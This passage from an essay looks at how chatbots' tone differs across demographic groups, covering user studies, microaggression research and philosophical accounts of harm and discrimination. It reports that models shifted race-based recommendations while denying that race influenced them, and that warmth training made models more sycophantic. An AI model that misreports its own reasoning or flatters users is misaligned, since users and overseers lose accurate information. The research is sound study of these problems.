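| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Sense of connection | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
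| Overall preference | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The researchers predicted that people would favor their own way of speaking on every measure. Among speakers of African American English, five of the six results were significant in the opposite direction. The effects on what people felt and did were small, but their stated preference was clearer. Some found the dialect version fun or relatable, while others thought it sounded like a joke. One disliked the idea of such language coming from a system programmed by "someone who isn't Black". Speakers of queer slang were more divided. The version that used it frustrated them more, but they also felt more connected to it.

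According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on standard English, but the difference among queer slang speakers could easily be due to chance. The main analysis left out about a fifth of participants, who hadn't recognized the dialect or slang. People who don't notice a chatbot's style may react to it less.

These numbers are consistent with the ratings that Fleisig and colleagues collected for imitated replies, but they don't measure the effects of condescension, which is different from imitating a dialect. Both studies suggest that a developer can't fix a disparity by having the chatbot mirror each user's dialect, and that two minority groups can react differently to the same policy.

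### Experiments that vary the tone itself

Several recent experiments have varied a chatbot's tone and measured the results. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as ordering a burger and fries. A chatbot then corrected them. The direct version told them "You should not eat" the meal, and the polite version asked whether they had considered something healthier. A third version expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

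The direct version produced the most resentment at being told what to do (reactance) and the weakest intentions to follow the advice. People accepted the polite version more readily but found it dull. The scenes were imaginary and participants didn't have to act on the advice, so the results concern intentions rather than behavior.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) provides some evidence from real conversations. It describes an experiment on Reddit in which chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments. Participants in the first wave were defensive and found the bots condescending, so the researchers told the next set of bots to be more casual and to dwell less on the offending comment. This suggests that users can recognize condescension in a chatbot without being asked about it in a survey. But these users had just had a comment removed, and they might have found anyone who tried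 to correct them condescending.

Warmth has had less predictable effects than bluntness. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang had 407 people decide whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant built on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. The warm version used the same arguments as the neutral one but added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question".

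Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, as measured by the change in people's confidence in the experts, but had no detectable effect on their decisions. In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Explanations tailored to the person's job or hobbies also made the assistant less persuasive, but not when they were combined with warmth.

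*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found a similar difference between impressions and actions. Chatbots that asked for charitable donations seemed marginally more benevolent when they were submissive rather than authoritative, but this difference in manner did not affect how much people gave. Optimistic chatbots seemed more trustworthy and competent than pessimistic ones.

People may also judge warmth partly by how useful a reply is. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a model's warmth from the lowest to the highest level increased its warmth rating by 2.83 points, and raising its competence from the lowest to the highest level increased the same rating by 0.86 points. If this holds more widely, users may find a vague but friendly answer less warm than a developer would expect.

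Tone can therefore change how people feel about a chatbot, but its effect on what they do is less certain. The experiments also used much larger differences in tone than those found when researchers swap names. A flat command or a row of emojis is much easier to notice than a slight tendency toward simpler words. All of these experiments assigned tone at random, so none tested how people react to a tone that a chatbot adopted because of their race, gender or dialect.

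### Evidence from slights between people

Psychologists have long studied a closer human equivalent, the microaggression, which is a brief and often unintended slight that conveys a low view of a person's group. Praising a Black colleague for being articulate is a common example. Wenzel and colleagues note that people of color also describe White listeners asking them to repeat themselves.

People who report more microaggressions also tend to report more distress. *Associations Between Microaggression and Adjustment Outcomes* (Lui and Quezada, 2019) combined the results of 72 studies and found an average correlation of roughly 0.2 with poorer psychological adjustment. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation in adjustment.

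Scott Lilienfeld, a clinical psychologist, argued in *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence* (2017) that such correlations don't show that microaggressions cause distress. He considered the concept too vague to measure well, since whether a remark counts can depend on how the listener takes it. Researchers also relied almost entirely on people's reports of what others had said to them and what it meant. Lilienfeld didn't deny that people experience slights. He called for better research and a halt to training programs based on the existing work. He also wanted microaggressions renamed, because "aggression" suggests a hostile motive that nobody had demonstrated.

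His most serious objection concerns personality. People who are more prone to negative emotions may both notice more slights and feel more distress. If this trait correlated 0.45 with each, it would produce a correlation of about 0.2 (0.45 × 0.45) between noticing slights and feeling distress, even if slights did no harm.

Derald Wing Sue, whose work had made the term "microaggression" widely known, defended the research in *Microaggressions and "Evidence"* (2017), arguing that Lilienfeld gave too little weight to the experience of the people on the receiving end. That is a fair point about whose testimony to take seriously, but it doesn't help separate the effect of slights from the effect of personality. Monnica Williams gave a more empirical defense in *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* (2020). In a 2018 study of African Americans, she and two coauthors had already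 found that the link between microaggressions and anxiety, stress and trauma symptoms remained after they adjusted for proneness to negative emotion.

Diary studies address the objection more directly because they compare each person's bad days with the same person's good days. In *Racial Microaggressions and Daily Well-Being Among Asian Americans* (2013), Anthony Ong and colleagues followed 152 students for two weeks. About 78% reported at least one microaggression, and on days when students reported more than usual, they also reported more negative emotion and more physical symptoms. A stable personality trait can't explain why the same student feels worse on some days than on others. But a bad mood could make someone more likely to notice a slight, so the direction of cause remains uncertain.

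Lilienfeld's criticism applies less to the voice assistant experiment, which randomly assigned some participants to encounter more errors. This rules out personality as the explanation for the overall difference, but it doesn't show that participants experienced the errors as racial slights, which is how Wenzel and colleagues interpret the pattern.

### Whether people hear a chatbot as they hear a person

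A slight from a person may hurt because it reveals what that person thinks of the recipient. Research on microaggressions may therefore be a poor guide to users' reactions if they think of a chatbot as a machine with no opinion of them, and a better one if they respond to it as they would to a member of a particular social group.

Many people associate AI with a race. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) asked 459 American adults which racial or ethnic group they associated with six technologies, including AI, chatbots and self-driving cars. Equal numbers of participants were White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants chose White for 72% of the technologies on average.

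A list of races pushes people to pick one, so the researchers let a second sample of 465 write whatever they liked. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White. White was therefore the answer for about 53% of the technologies (0.75 × 0.71), a less striking majority. The question also suggested that a technology might have a race, so the study doesn't show that people think about a chatbot's race while using it.

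Both samples showed the pattern regardless of participants' race. Further studies linked the pattern to greater trust in AI recommendations. People also gave a system less intellectually demanding work when the researchers described it as trained on data from Black and Latino adults.

A condescending reply might plausibly resemble a familiar kind of slight to a Black user who hears the chatbot as White, but none of these studies tested this. Wenzel and colleagues gave their assistant a voice that listeners tend to hear as a White woman's, and suggest repeating the experiment with a voice that users hear as Black.

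Other research suggests caution in applying findings about people to machines. George Washington University's *New Study* (2023) describes a simulated travel booking in which people rated Black chatbots as more competent and more human than White or Asian ones, contrary to common stereotypes. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that researchers disagree about whether racial biases toward robots last outside the laboratory. People may also hold an AI less accountable than a human for biased behavior and shift some of the AI's share of the blame to those who trained it, according to *Blame the Bot?*, a summary of one psychology project.

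### Seeing only one reply

Researchers find a tone disparity by comparing replies, but a user normally sees only one. A student whose algebra explanation describes a mystery number in a box doesn't know that someone else got two lines of algebra. She can judge whether the explanation suits her, but she can't tell whether it reflects her name, her wording or the way the chatbot explains algebra to everybody.

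Speech recognition errors are easier to compare than differences in chatbot tone because they often happen around other people. One of Liang and Wassink's participants had noticed that people nearby who weren't people of color had no trouble with the same technology. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, and even if two friends compared replies, the chatbot's random variation could explain the difference.

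Users can recognize some insulting replies without seeing what other users received. When Claude told a fictitious Russian villager that a subject lay beyond his life experience, any reader could see the insult. Users are therefore most likely to notice the rare and blatant cases, and complaints to a company are a poor way to detect a slight difference in tone across millions of replies.

Users can also suspect a disparity where there is none. Some speakers of standard English in the study by Fleisig and colleagues found ChatGPT "excessively friendly" or stilted, though they had not been singled out for different treatment. A user from a group that people often patronize might reasonably think the same tone was a response to their identity. Liang and Wassink cite research on women of color at work that found ambiguous slights tended to provoke shame and self-blame, while clearer ones provoked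 anger at the person responsible. A chatbot's tone is usually ambiguous, so some users may blame themselves.

Differences in tone can affect users who don't notice them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear. A user who enjoyed the warmer replies might never learn that the answers had become less accurate, and ratings of tone would not reveal the drop in accuracy.

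A direct test would randomly give each user either the reply a chatbot writes for their own demographic group or the reply it writes for another group. Neither the users nor the people scoring the results would know which version each user received. Researchers could then measure how much users learned, how they felt and whether they used the chatbot again. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on tone disparities.

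Detecting small effects on users requires large experiments. An experiment that compares two groups needs about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual significance level. An effect of 0.2, about the size that Basoah and colleagues found for trust, requires 400 people per group. An effect of 0.05 requires 6,400, which is expensive for a university laboratory but easy for a company with millions of users.

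## Whether a difference in tone leaves the user worse off

A large enough experiment could show that the easier algebra explanation made students feel slightly less capable, or that it taught them slightly more. Philosophers would still disagree about whether either result amounted to a harm, because their accounts of harm lead to different conclusions about the same student.

### Worse off than she would have been

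On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Philosophers apply the account by imagining the closest possible world without the event, a situation otherwise as similar as possible to the real one. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) calls an event harmful overall if the person is better off in that world than she is as a result of the event. In a new paper announced in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh criticizes such accounts but says they are still dominant.

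Whether the second algebra student is worse off depends on which event we imagine had not happened. If she had not received that exact wording, she would probably have received another easy explanation, because chatbots vary their wording at random, so the wording did not leave her worse off. If the demographic cue had not influenced the chatbot, she would have received the two-line answer, and with no chatbot she would have had no help.

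An event can also harm someone in one respect and benefit her overall. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) gives the example of a football player who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury is a harm even if the goal and the bonus she earns for it leave her better off. Similarly, the easier explanation could hurt the student's pride and still benefit her overall by teaching her more algebra.

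Unruh raises two objections to the counterfactual account that bear on chatbots. One is that it can't distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. In her example, which she takes from an earlier paper, Batman plans to give Robin some golf clubs, but tries them out and keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't tried them, but it seems odd to say he was harmed. Similarly, if a chatbot gives everyone a good plain answer but adds a clever shortcut for users with men's names, a woman who doesn't get the shortcut is harmed on this account, because she would have been better off with it. Many people would call this unfair but say she had only missed out on a benefit.

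The other objection involves a man whose nose somebody would have broken whatever happened. Breaking it leaves him no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet it plainly harms him. Similarly, if every other chatbot and tutor available to the student would also have talked down to her, this chatbot's condescension leaves her no worse off. By this test, the more common condescension becomes, the harder it is to call any instance of it harmful.

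### Being in a bad state

On non-comparative accounts, harm means being badly off, whatever the alternative would have been. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* shows the appeal of this view with the case of Jimmy, who has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. His condition still looks like a harm, even though he isn't worse off than he would otherwise have been, since he would not have existed.

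Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, argues that an action harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even when they owe their existence to it. She later adds the trauma and deep emotional problems of a child whose parent can't provide enough support. She offers these as clear cases rather than a complete definition. On her view, an action can harm someone and still be permissible. She accepts that a surgeon who removes an appendix harms the patient by cutting her open, but the operation is permissible because the alternative is much worse.

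The brief sting of a patronizing explanation is far milder than anything on Harman's list. A reply that left a user humiliated, or convinced that he was stupid, would more plausibly count as harm. Whether either reply harms the user doesn't depend on what the other student received. A chatbot that humiliates everybody equally harms them all, but a developer who measured only the gap between groups would find nothing wrong.

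Non-comparative accounts have trouble with people who lose something but are still doing well. Unruh's example is a professor who takes a drug that lowers her very high IQ by a few points. She is not badly off, but she seems to have been harmed. Shiffrin, a philosopher who defends a non-comparative account, is willing to accept that such losses may not be harms. She doubts, for example, that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars has been harmed.

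Unruh's own solution combines two tests. A person suffers harm if she is badly off, or if her well-being is lower than it was before. The algebra student therefore suffers harm if the reply leaves her miserable or less confident than before. She doesn't suffer harm if she merely learns less than she could have, since she still knows more algebra than she did. On this account, much of what researchers call quality-of-service harm is not harm, because even a second-rate explanation usually leaves the user better off than before. A defender of the account could still say that unequal service is unfair, but that is a different complaint, and Unruh thinks that missing a benefit doesn't generally entitle people to compensation as losing one does.

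### Setbacks to interests

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg based his account of harm on interests, the things in which a person has a stake. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, explains that Feinberg distinguished two senses of the word. In one, a harm is any setback to an interest. In the other, to harm people is to wrong them, or treat them unjustly. Feinberg wanted to know when the law may restrict someone's freedom to prevent harm to others, and for that purpose he counted only setbacks that are also wrongs.

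Feinberg also excluded from harm what he called hurts and offenses, which are unpleasant but don't set back an interest. A student who winces at a reply about a mystery number in a box and then finishes her homework has suffered a hurt. If several such replies lead her to give up mathematics, they have set back her interest in an education. Whether the setback also wrongs her depends on what the developer owed her.

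Feinberg describes a person so frail that a sneeze could blow him over. He can't demand that the government stop others from sneezing, and a developer might say the same about users who are unusually sensitive to tone. The comparison works for one user with a rare dislike of the word "simply", but it is much weaker for a group that has often met with condescension. Black participants in the voice assistant experiment reacted more strongly than White participants to the same scripted errors, and a developer who knows of such results can predict who will be hurt. A user who objects to condescension is also asking only to be treated as other users already are, whereas the frail man would need others to give up a normal activity.

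### What to compare the reply with

Most of these accounts need a baseline, a situation to compare with the person's actual one. The table shows how much the baseline matters, using invented scores for how good each outcome is for the user. A confident student finds the easy explanation a bit insulting, so it scores 4 for her. A beginner finds it helpful, so it scores 7 for her.

| Compared with | Confident student | Beginner |
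|---|---|---|
| The two-line answer that the other group gets | 4 − 6 = −2 | 7 − 3 = +4 |
| A reply in the tone she would have chosen | 4 − 7 = −3 | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| No chatbot | 4 − 1 = +3 | 7 − 1 = +6 |

Whether a reply leaves the user worse off depends on what it is compared with. Almost any useful answer, however rude, is a benefit compared with having no chatbot, but almost every reply is a harm compared with the user's ideal tone, which few replies match. Preferences are also an imperfect guide to a person's interests, because people who are used to poor treatment may come to expect it and not mind it. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences.

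Paired comparisons use the tone of the other group's reply as the baseline. This is useful because the chatbot demonstrably could have given that reply. But the other group's reply may also be bad, so a developer could remove every harm measured this way by making the chatbot equally condescending to everyone.

Cohen describes a similar problem, in which a man in a boat turns away from a drowning woman, Sue. She was already drowning when he arrived, so in one sense he has done nothing to her. Some philosophers reply that harm should be measured against the statistically normal condition, which for Sue is being on dry land. For chatbots, the norm might be the reply that most users get, but that would build the majority's preferences into the definition of harm.

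The philosopher Alastair Norcross concludes that an act is harmful only in comparison with a particular alternative. In his view, an act can be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, but there is no further fact about whether it harms them. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, rejects this and defends the ordinary idea that some acts simply harm people.

We don't have to settle that dispute to assess tone disparities, because the relevant comparison depends on what a company is deciding. If it is deciding whether to release a chatbot, it should compare the chatbot with having none. Once it has chosen to offer the chatbot and is deciding whether to correct a disparity, it should compare the chatbot with the same chatbot without the demographic cue's influence. On that second comparison, the easy reply harms the confident student and benefits the beginner.

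### Adapting to the user

The beginner's case is the best argument for letting tone vary. Good teachers explain algebra differently to different students, and a doctor uses plainer words with a patient than with a colleague. People adjust to each other in conversation all the time, and someone who refused to would seem cold or obtuse. A chatbot that gave everyone the two-line answer would treat users identically but leave the beginner stuck.

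This argument supports adapting to evidence of what a user needs, but membership in a demographic group is usually weak evidence. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 55% of group A and 45% of group B want an easy explanation, while the rest want a short answer. If the chatbot gives everyone the short answer, it disappoints half of its users. If it gives the easy explanation to all of group A and the short answer to all of group B, it still disappoints 45% of each group.

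The chatbot now makes fewer mistakes in total, but it makes all the patronizing ones with group A. Under the uniform policy, nobody got an unwanted easy explanation, whereas now 45% of group A do. Asking users whether they want more explanation would satisfy nearly everyone without using the cue.

A student's own words are usually better evidence of what they need than their demographic group is. If a student writes "I've never understood what x means", that is a good reason to explain it. Writing style is harder to interpret, because hedging can invite an informal reply but can also be a habit that is more common among women.

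### When adaptation becomes stereotype

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2025), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested whether chatbots adapt only when users want them to. They found that the models made racially stereotypical recommendations whether or not users revealed their race deliberately. They sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven models, asking which universities to consider or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race outright ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organization that serves Black communities, or wrote in a dialect. The researchers used government statistics to calculate the share of people at each recommended place who belonged to the user's racial group.

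Stating a race had the largest effect for everyone except White users. Mentioning an associated interest or organization had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect alone made little or no difference. After each set of recommendations, the researchers asked the model whether the user's race had influenced it. The table shows the results for neighborhoods recommended by one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

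| User's race | Share of own group, no cue given | Cue given, model denied that race mattered | Cue given, model said race mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.6% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| Black | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 32.6% | 38.7% | 47.2% |
| Asian | 9.9% | 12.9% | 17.5% |

Kantharuban and colleagues report that every model they tested shifted its recommendations for Black, Hispanic and Asian users even when it denied using race, but the size of the shift varied widely. When GPT-4o mini denied using race, the universities it recommended to Black users were 11.18% Black on average, compared with 11.17% when there was no racial cue.

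These percentages don't show whether a chatbot is adapting to a user or stereotyping her. A Black student who mentions her race when asking about universities may want to hear about historically Black colleges, and a list of them would then be good advice. The same list could be presumptuous if she had mentioned only her volunteer work. Kantharuban's team therefore looks at whether the user has signaled that she wants her identity taken into account, and argues that a chatbot should disclose when it has taken her identity into account.

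An adaptation that users want can still be a stereotype if it treats everyone in a group as the same kind of person. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both took race into account when they recommended neighborhoods to users who said they were Black, but Llama's recommendations were far narrower. The neighborhoods it recommended were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, compared with more than half for Gemini's.

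The evidence closest to tone is in the reasons the models gave. Although all users described the same worries about cost and had similar test scores, and some differed only in dialect, the models emphasized lenient admissions more for Hispanic users and part-time work more for Black users. When recommending neighborhoods, they described places to Hispanic users as "chef-friendly" and to Asian users as "foodie-friendly". These were among the words most strongly associated with each group, but such words can still be rare, so the examples are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. Still, telling one applicant about lenient admissions suggests a low opinion of her chances, even if the recommended university is a good one.

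With every cue removed, the recommendations still fit white users better than other users, who had to reveal their race to get results that fit them equally well. White users got much the same results whether or not they revealed theirs. If tone works the same way, a chatbot that ignored identity would use a default tone that suits some groups better than others.

A reasonable test for tone is whether the cue that prompted it bears on the user's needs, and whether she could see and correct the assumption. The chatbot passes both parts when it responds to a student saying she is new to algebra, because she supplied the reason herself. If it responded to her name, it had little reason to think she needed help, and she can't correct an assumption she doesn't know it made.

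### Whether a representational harm needs an effect

Stereotyped or demeaning replies are the standard examples of representational harm, but researchers disagree about whether such a reply must affect anyone to be harmful. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) apply the philosopher J. L. Austin's analysis of speech. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", Austin would distinguish three things: the words, the act performed in saying them (a request) and the effects, such as the salt being passed. Corvi and colleagues classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as acts a system performs with words, and the harm as an effect of those acts.

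Corvi and colleagues define a representational harm by its effect, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy in which some groups have less power, status or opportunity than others. They hold that this happens as soon as the system generates the output, whether or not the output then changes people's beliefs or feelings.

This view is formally about effects, but in practice it is close to the view that demeaning content is harmful in itself. If Claude writes that a subject is beyond a villager's life experience, and the user closes the window before reading it, it is hard to see how the sentence has entrenched anything. Corvi's team also argues that a chatbot's words get their meaning from how a human hearer understands them, because the system has no intentions of its own. An unread sentence has no hearer, so it is harder to explain how it could have an effect the moment it is generated.

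The taxonomy also fits the algebra example poorly. It includes infantilizing, which means representing a group as lacking the rights and agency of adults, and an explanation about a mystery number in a box could be infantilizing in the everyday sense. But its examples are mostly statements about groups, such as "[Social group] are such babies". An output must also bring a hierarchy or one of its groups to mind before it can entrench the hierarchy, and the algebra reply mentions no group. Only a comparison with the other student's reply reveals a pattern. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they classify particular outputs, not differences across many outputs.

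Their definition of quality-of-service harm fits better. It covers outputs that distribute resources or opportunities unequally, in line with an existing hierarchy. If the chatbot regularly gave one group less thorough explanations, the pattern would qualify as harm even if each reply were unobjectionable on its own.

Chien and Danks take nearly the opposite position, defining representational harm as a change in a person's beliefs, attention, feelings or the options they consider. On this view, a demeaning sentence can cause the harm and hostile behavior is evidence of it, but neither is the harm itself. They object that other definitions leave it unclear whether a system's output causes inequality or merely reflects it.

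In one of Chien and Danks's examples, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets a list of men. A girl who plays soccer might conclude that she has little chance of a career in it, while another reader might only learn some names. They argue that whether the list does harm depends on how it affects each reader. They suggest measuring such effects with existing psychological questionnaires before and after a conversation, though some could take years to appear and would be hard to trace to a particular conversation.

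Chien and Danks have the better view on the narrower question of whether the user is worse off. A reply that changes nothing about a person's feelings, beliefs or prospects has not made her worse off, however offensive it is. Their view implies that a user who laughs off an insult has suffered no representational harm, but it seems mistaken to conclude that nothing was wrong with the insult. Some philosophers would say that the reply demeaned him anyway, as Deborah Hellman's account would allow, though that objection may be about something other than harm.

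### Wrongs that do no harm

In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) argue that research on algorithms regularly confuses being harmed with being wronged. A justified layoff can harm an employee without wronging her. The reverse can also happen. In an example they adapt from an earlier paper, a hiring algorithm at Company A rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected class. She dislikes Company A, would have turned down its offer and happily takes a job at Company B, so the rejection wrongs her without leaving her worse off.

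Diberardino and colleagues base the distinction on Feinberg and criticize other researchers for defining harm as a wrongful setback. That criticism is a little unfair, since Feinberg himself defined harm this way when discussing the limits of the law. Under either definition, the distinction lets us ask whether a disparity in tone could wrong a user who never notices it and loses nothing by it.

If the second student enjoys the easy explanation, learns as much as the first student and never finds out that her name prompted it, she is unharmed on every account of harm above. But if a human teacher chose the easy textbook for her because of her surname, she would still have grounds to complain that he judged her ability without looking at her work, even if the book suited her.

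The hiring case is clearer than this one because people have a recognized right not to lose a job offer through discrimination, while nobody has established a similar right to the same tone from a chatbot. A disparity that users don't notice most plausibly wrongs them when it rests on a low estimate of their ability or standing. The case is much weaker for a slight tendency to write more formally to users with Asian names, which doesn't obviously express any judgment about them.

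A wrong also needs someone to commit it. Diberardino's team points out that an earthquake can harm people but can't wrong them, while a builder who ignores safety rules can do both. A chatbot is presumably more like the earthquake, so any wrong would be the developer's. Whether there was one would depend partly on what the developer knew and intended.

The threshold matters for their advice to developers, which is that no one should create a system if they can reasonably anticipate that it will produce a wrong. If every systematic difference in tone were a wrong, this rule would forbid almost any chatbot, because researchers with enough data can find some difference in most of them. Either the rule is too strict or very small differences are not wrongs in themselves. The second is more plausible, but small differences might still become serious when there are a great many of them.

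### Many small slights to one person

At the rate in OpenAI's data, a user with a female name who asked 1,000 questions would get the simpler of two replies about 42 more times than a user with a male name. Most of these replies would not be condescending, and few users would notice any of them.

The cumulative effect of patronizing replies depends mainly on how quickly the effect of each one fades. Suppose each reply lowers a student's confidence by *d*, and between replies she recovers a fraction *r* of her total loss. Her loss grows until recovery offsets each new drop, and it levels off at *d*/*r*. If each reply lowers her confidence by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale and she recovers a tenth of her loss each time, her loss never exceeds 1 point. If she recovers only a hundredth, the limit is 10 points, which could well affect whether she continues with mathematics.

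No published experiment appears to have measured this rate of recovery for chatbot tone. The diary studies of microaggressions found worse moods on the same day, and the voice assistant experiment measured feelings immediately after the session, so we can't tell from either what remains after a month. The effect also might not simply fade, since a student could get used to the tone and stop minding, or begin to see a pattern and mind each reply more than the last.

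A harm can build up in steps too small to notice. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, and it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

Chatbots are an easier case than Parfit's when a single company is responsible for all the replies. We can evaluate the company's decision to leave the disparity in place, instead of asking whether the 300th easy explanation harmed the student. On the counterfactual account, that decision harmed her if she is worse off after two years with the chatbot than she would have been without the disparity, even if no single reply made a detectable difference.

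### Many users, each barely affected

Small effects can add up across a group when a small change in probability produces serious harm for a few people. If a disparity raises each student's chance of dropping algebra by 1 in 100,000, and ten million students use the chatbot, about 100 more of them will drop it. Those 100 students suffer a real setback, although nobody could identify them. Chien and Danks's example of a system that slightly discourages job applications is similar, because the small average effect comes from particular people who don't apply.

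No experiment could detect a change that small. If one student in ten would have dropped algebra anyway, researchers would need about 14 billion students in each group, by the same rule of thumb used for other small effects. A company could therefore cause such a harm without being able to measure it directly.

In the other situation, the effect is tiny for everyone. Suppose ten million users each feel one second of irritation and then forget it. That adds up to 116 days of irritation, but no one experiences more than a second of it. On the counterfactual account, every user has suffered a very small harm, and someone who thinks harms can be summed may consider the total large. On a non-comparative account, no user is in a bad state, so there is nothing to add up. Most people would probably add up dropped courses but not seconds of irritation, which suggests that what matters is whether anyone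 ends up with a serious loss.

Differences in tone might also harm a group's reputation. This is more likely to happen through documents that users send to others than through private replies, which other people don't see. If chatbots write slightly plainer cover letters for people who hedge, and more of those people are women, employers could come to expect plainer letters from women. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

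Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' chatbots show the same disparity in tone. Each company can say that its contribution is negligible and that a user who switched to a competitor would be treated no better. Even if both claims are true, as they would be for any one of Parfit's torturers, users could still be worse off than if all the companies had corrected the disparity.

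## Whether harm requires intent

No published evidence suggests that any developer intended a chatbot to talk down to a demographic group. Some people conclude from this that a tone disparity can't be discrimination, while others think intent is irrelevant. These views may not conflict, because intent could be necessary for harm, for wrongful discrimination or for blame, and an argument about one of these may not settle the others.

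Intent here means aiming to treat a group worse or to express contempt for it. A company can know about a disparity and leave it alone without having either aim.

### Harm, discrimination and blame

Most accounts of harm don't require intent. The counterfactual, non-comparative and hybrid accounts all define harm by how a person fares, not by the purposes of whoever caused it. A student who gives up mathematics after a run of patronizing explanations has lost just as much even if no engineer planned it. Believing the insult was deliberate might upset her more, whether or not the belief was true. Feinberg's narrower sense of harm counts only wrongful setbacks, so intent could matter there, but only if it helps determine what is wrongful.

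Blame is different because it usually depends on what people meant, knew or could have found out. Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, separates blame from wrongness with an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A doctor wants to kill a patient he envies and gives him what he believes is a fatal dose of a painkiller. The dose is harmless and relieves the patient's pain. The doctor is a bad person, but giving the drug was the right thing to do, and a kind doctor should have done the same.

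Most of the dispute about intent concerns wrongful discrimination. Some invented cases show how the questions come apart.

| Case | Does it harm a user? | Is anyone to blame? | Is it wrongful discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue that nobody could have known about leads a chatbot to humiliate a student | Yes | No | Disputed |
| An engineer tells a chatbot to talk down to women, but a bug blocks the instruction | No | Yes | At most an attempt |
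| A company measures condescension toward one group and releases the chatbot anyway | Yes, if users suffer | Depends on its reasons | Disputed |

### The case for looking at attitudes

The best evidence that attitudes matter is that discrimination can seem wrong even when it does no damage. Sangiuliano's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Discrimination*, gives the example of a man who fires a woman because he dislikes women. She finds a better-paid job and never learns his reason, and the firing has no effect on women in general. He still seems to have wronged her, and his attitude is the obvious explanation, though philosophers disagree about which attitude makes the firing wrong.

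Jorge Garcia's *The Heart of Racism* (1996) treats racism as a vice, a failure, because of people's race, to care about them as one should. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014), his definition covers both someone who tries to injure members of a racial group and someone who "objectionably fails to take care not to injure them" because she disregards their interests. Garcia's *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis* (2018) adds that a person can wish a group well and still be racist if the goodwill is meager, never leads to action, or comes with condescension. He thinks a legal rule that requires intent to harm is too narrow to match morality.

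Garcia argues that an act's results can't determine whether the act was discriminatory, because they depend too much on luck. A racist attack might provoke such a backlash that it weakens racism in the long run, but it would still be racist.

In 1992, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander proposed a more precise test, that discrimination is wrong when it rests on a false belief that the victim has lower moral worth. Sangiuliano reports a counterexample from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in which animals are our moral equals and two scientists perform the same painful experiments on them. One scientist believes that animals matter less, while the other knows they are equals. The second scientist treats the animals at least as disrespectfully, although his belief about their worth is true. Alexander later gave up the view for a different reason. He had concluded that an agent's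 state of mind doesn't determine whether an act is permissible.

Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) avoids the counterexample by focusing on how people decide instead of what they believe. Eidelson holds that to respect someone as an equal, we must try to find out what her interests are, treat them as reasons, and give them the same weight as other people's unless something justifies doing otherwise. Both scientists fail this test, as would an employer who feels no hostility toward women but never considers how a decision affects them. Eidelson's view therefore requires a defect in deliberation but no malice, which makes it much easier to apply to a company than Alexander's.

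*No Disrespect*, an article criticizing accounts of this kind, replies that our reaction to such cases may really be a judgment of the person's character. The man who fired the woman would then be contemptible, like Thomson's doctor, but his attitude would not explain why the firing was wrong. The cases differ, however, because the doctor ought to give the drug whatever his reasons, whereas an employer is often free to keep or dismiss someone. A bad reason seems to make an otherwise permissible dismissal wrong.

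Hellman accepts that reasons matter in such cases but denies that intentions do. Her example is a homeowner who refuses to sell to a buyer because the buyer is Black. He could have refused for many other reasons, but she argues that this refusal is wrong because race affected the decision, whether or not he intended it to. Race can affect a decision without anyone noticing, which is why orchestras put a screen in front of musicians at auditions even when the director means to be fair.

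Alexander thought we sometimes need to know someone's intentions just to know what rule they are following. Suppose an attendant opens a swimming pool when he sees white swimmers coming and closes it when he sees Black swimmers. "Pool open" and "pool closed" are both acceptable rules, and Alexander argued that only the attendant's purpose shows that the real rule is "whites only".

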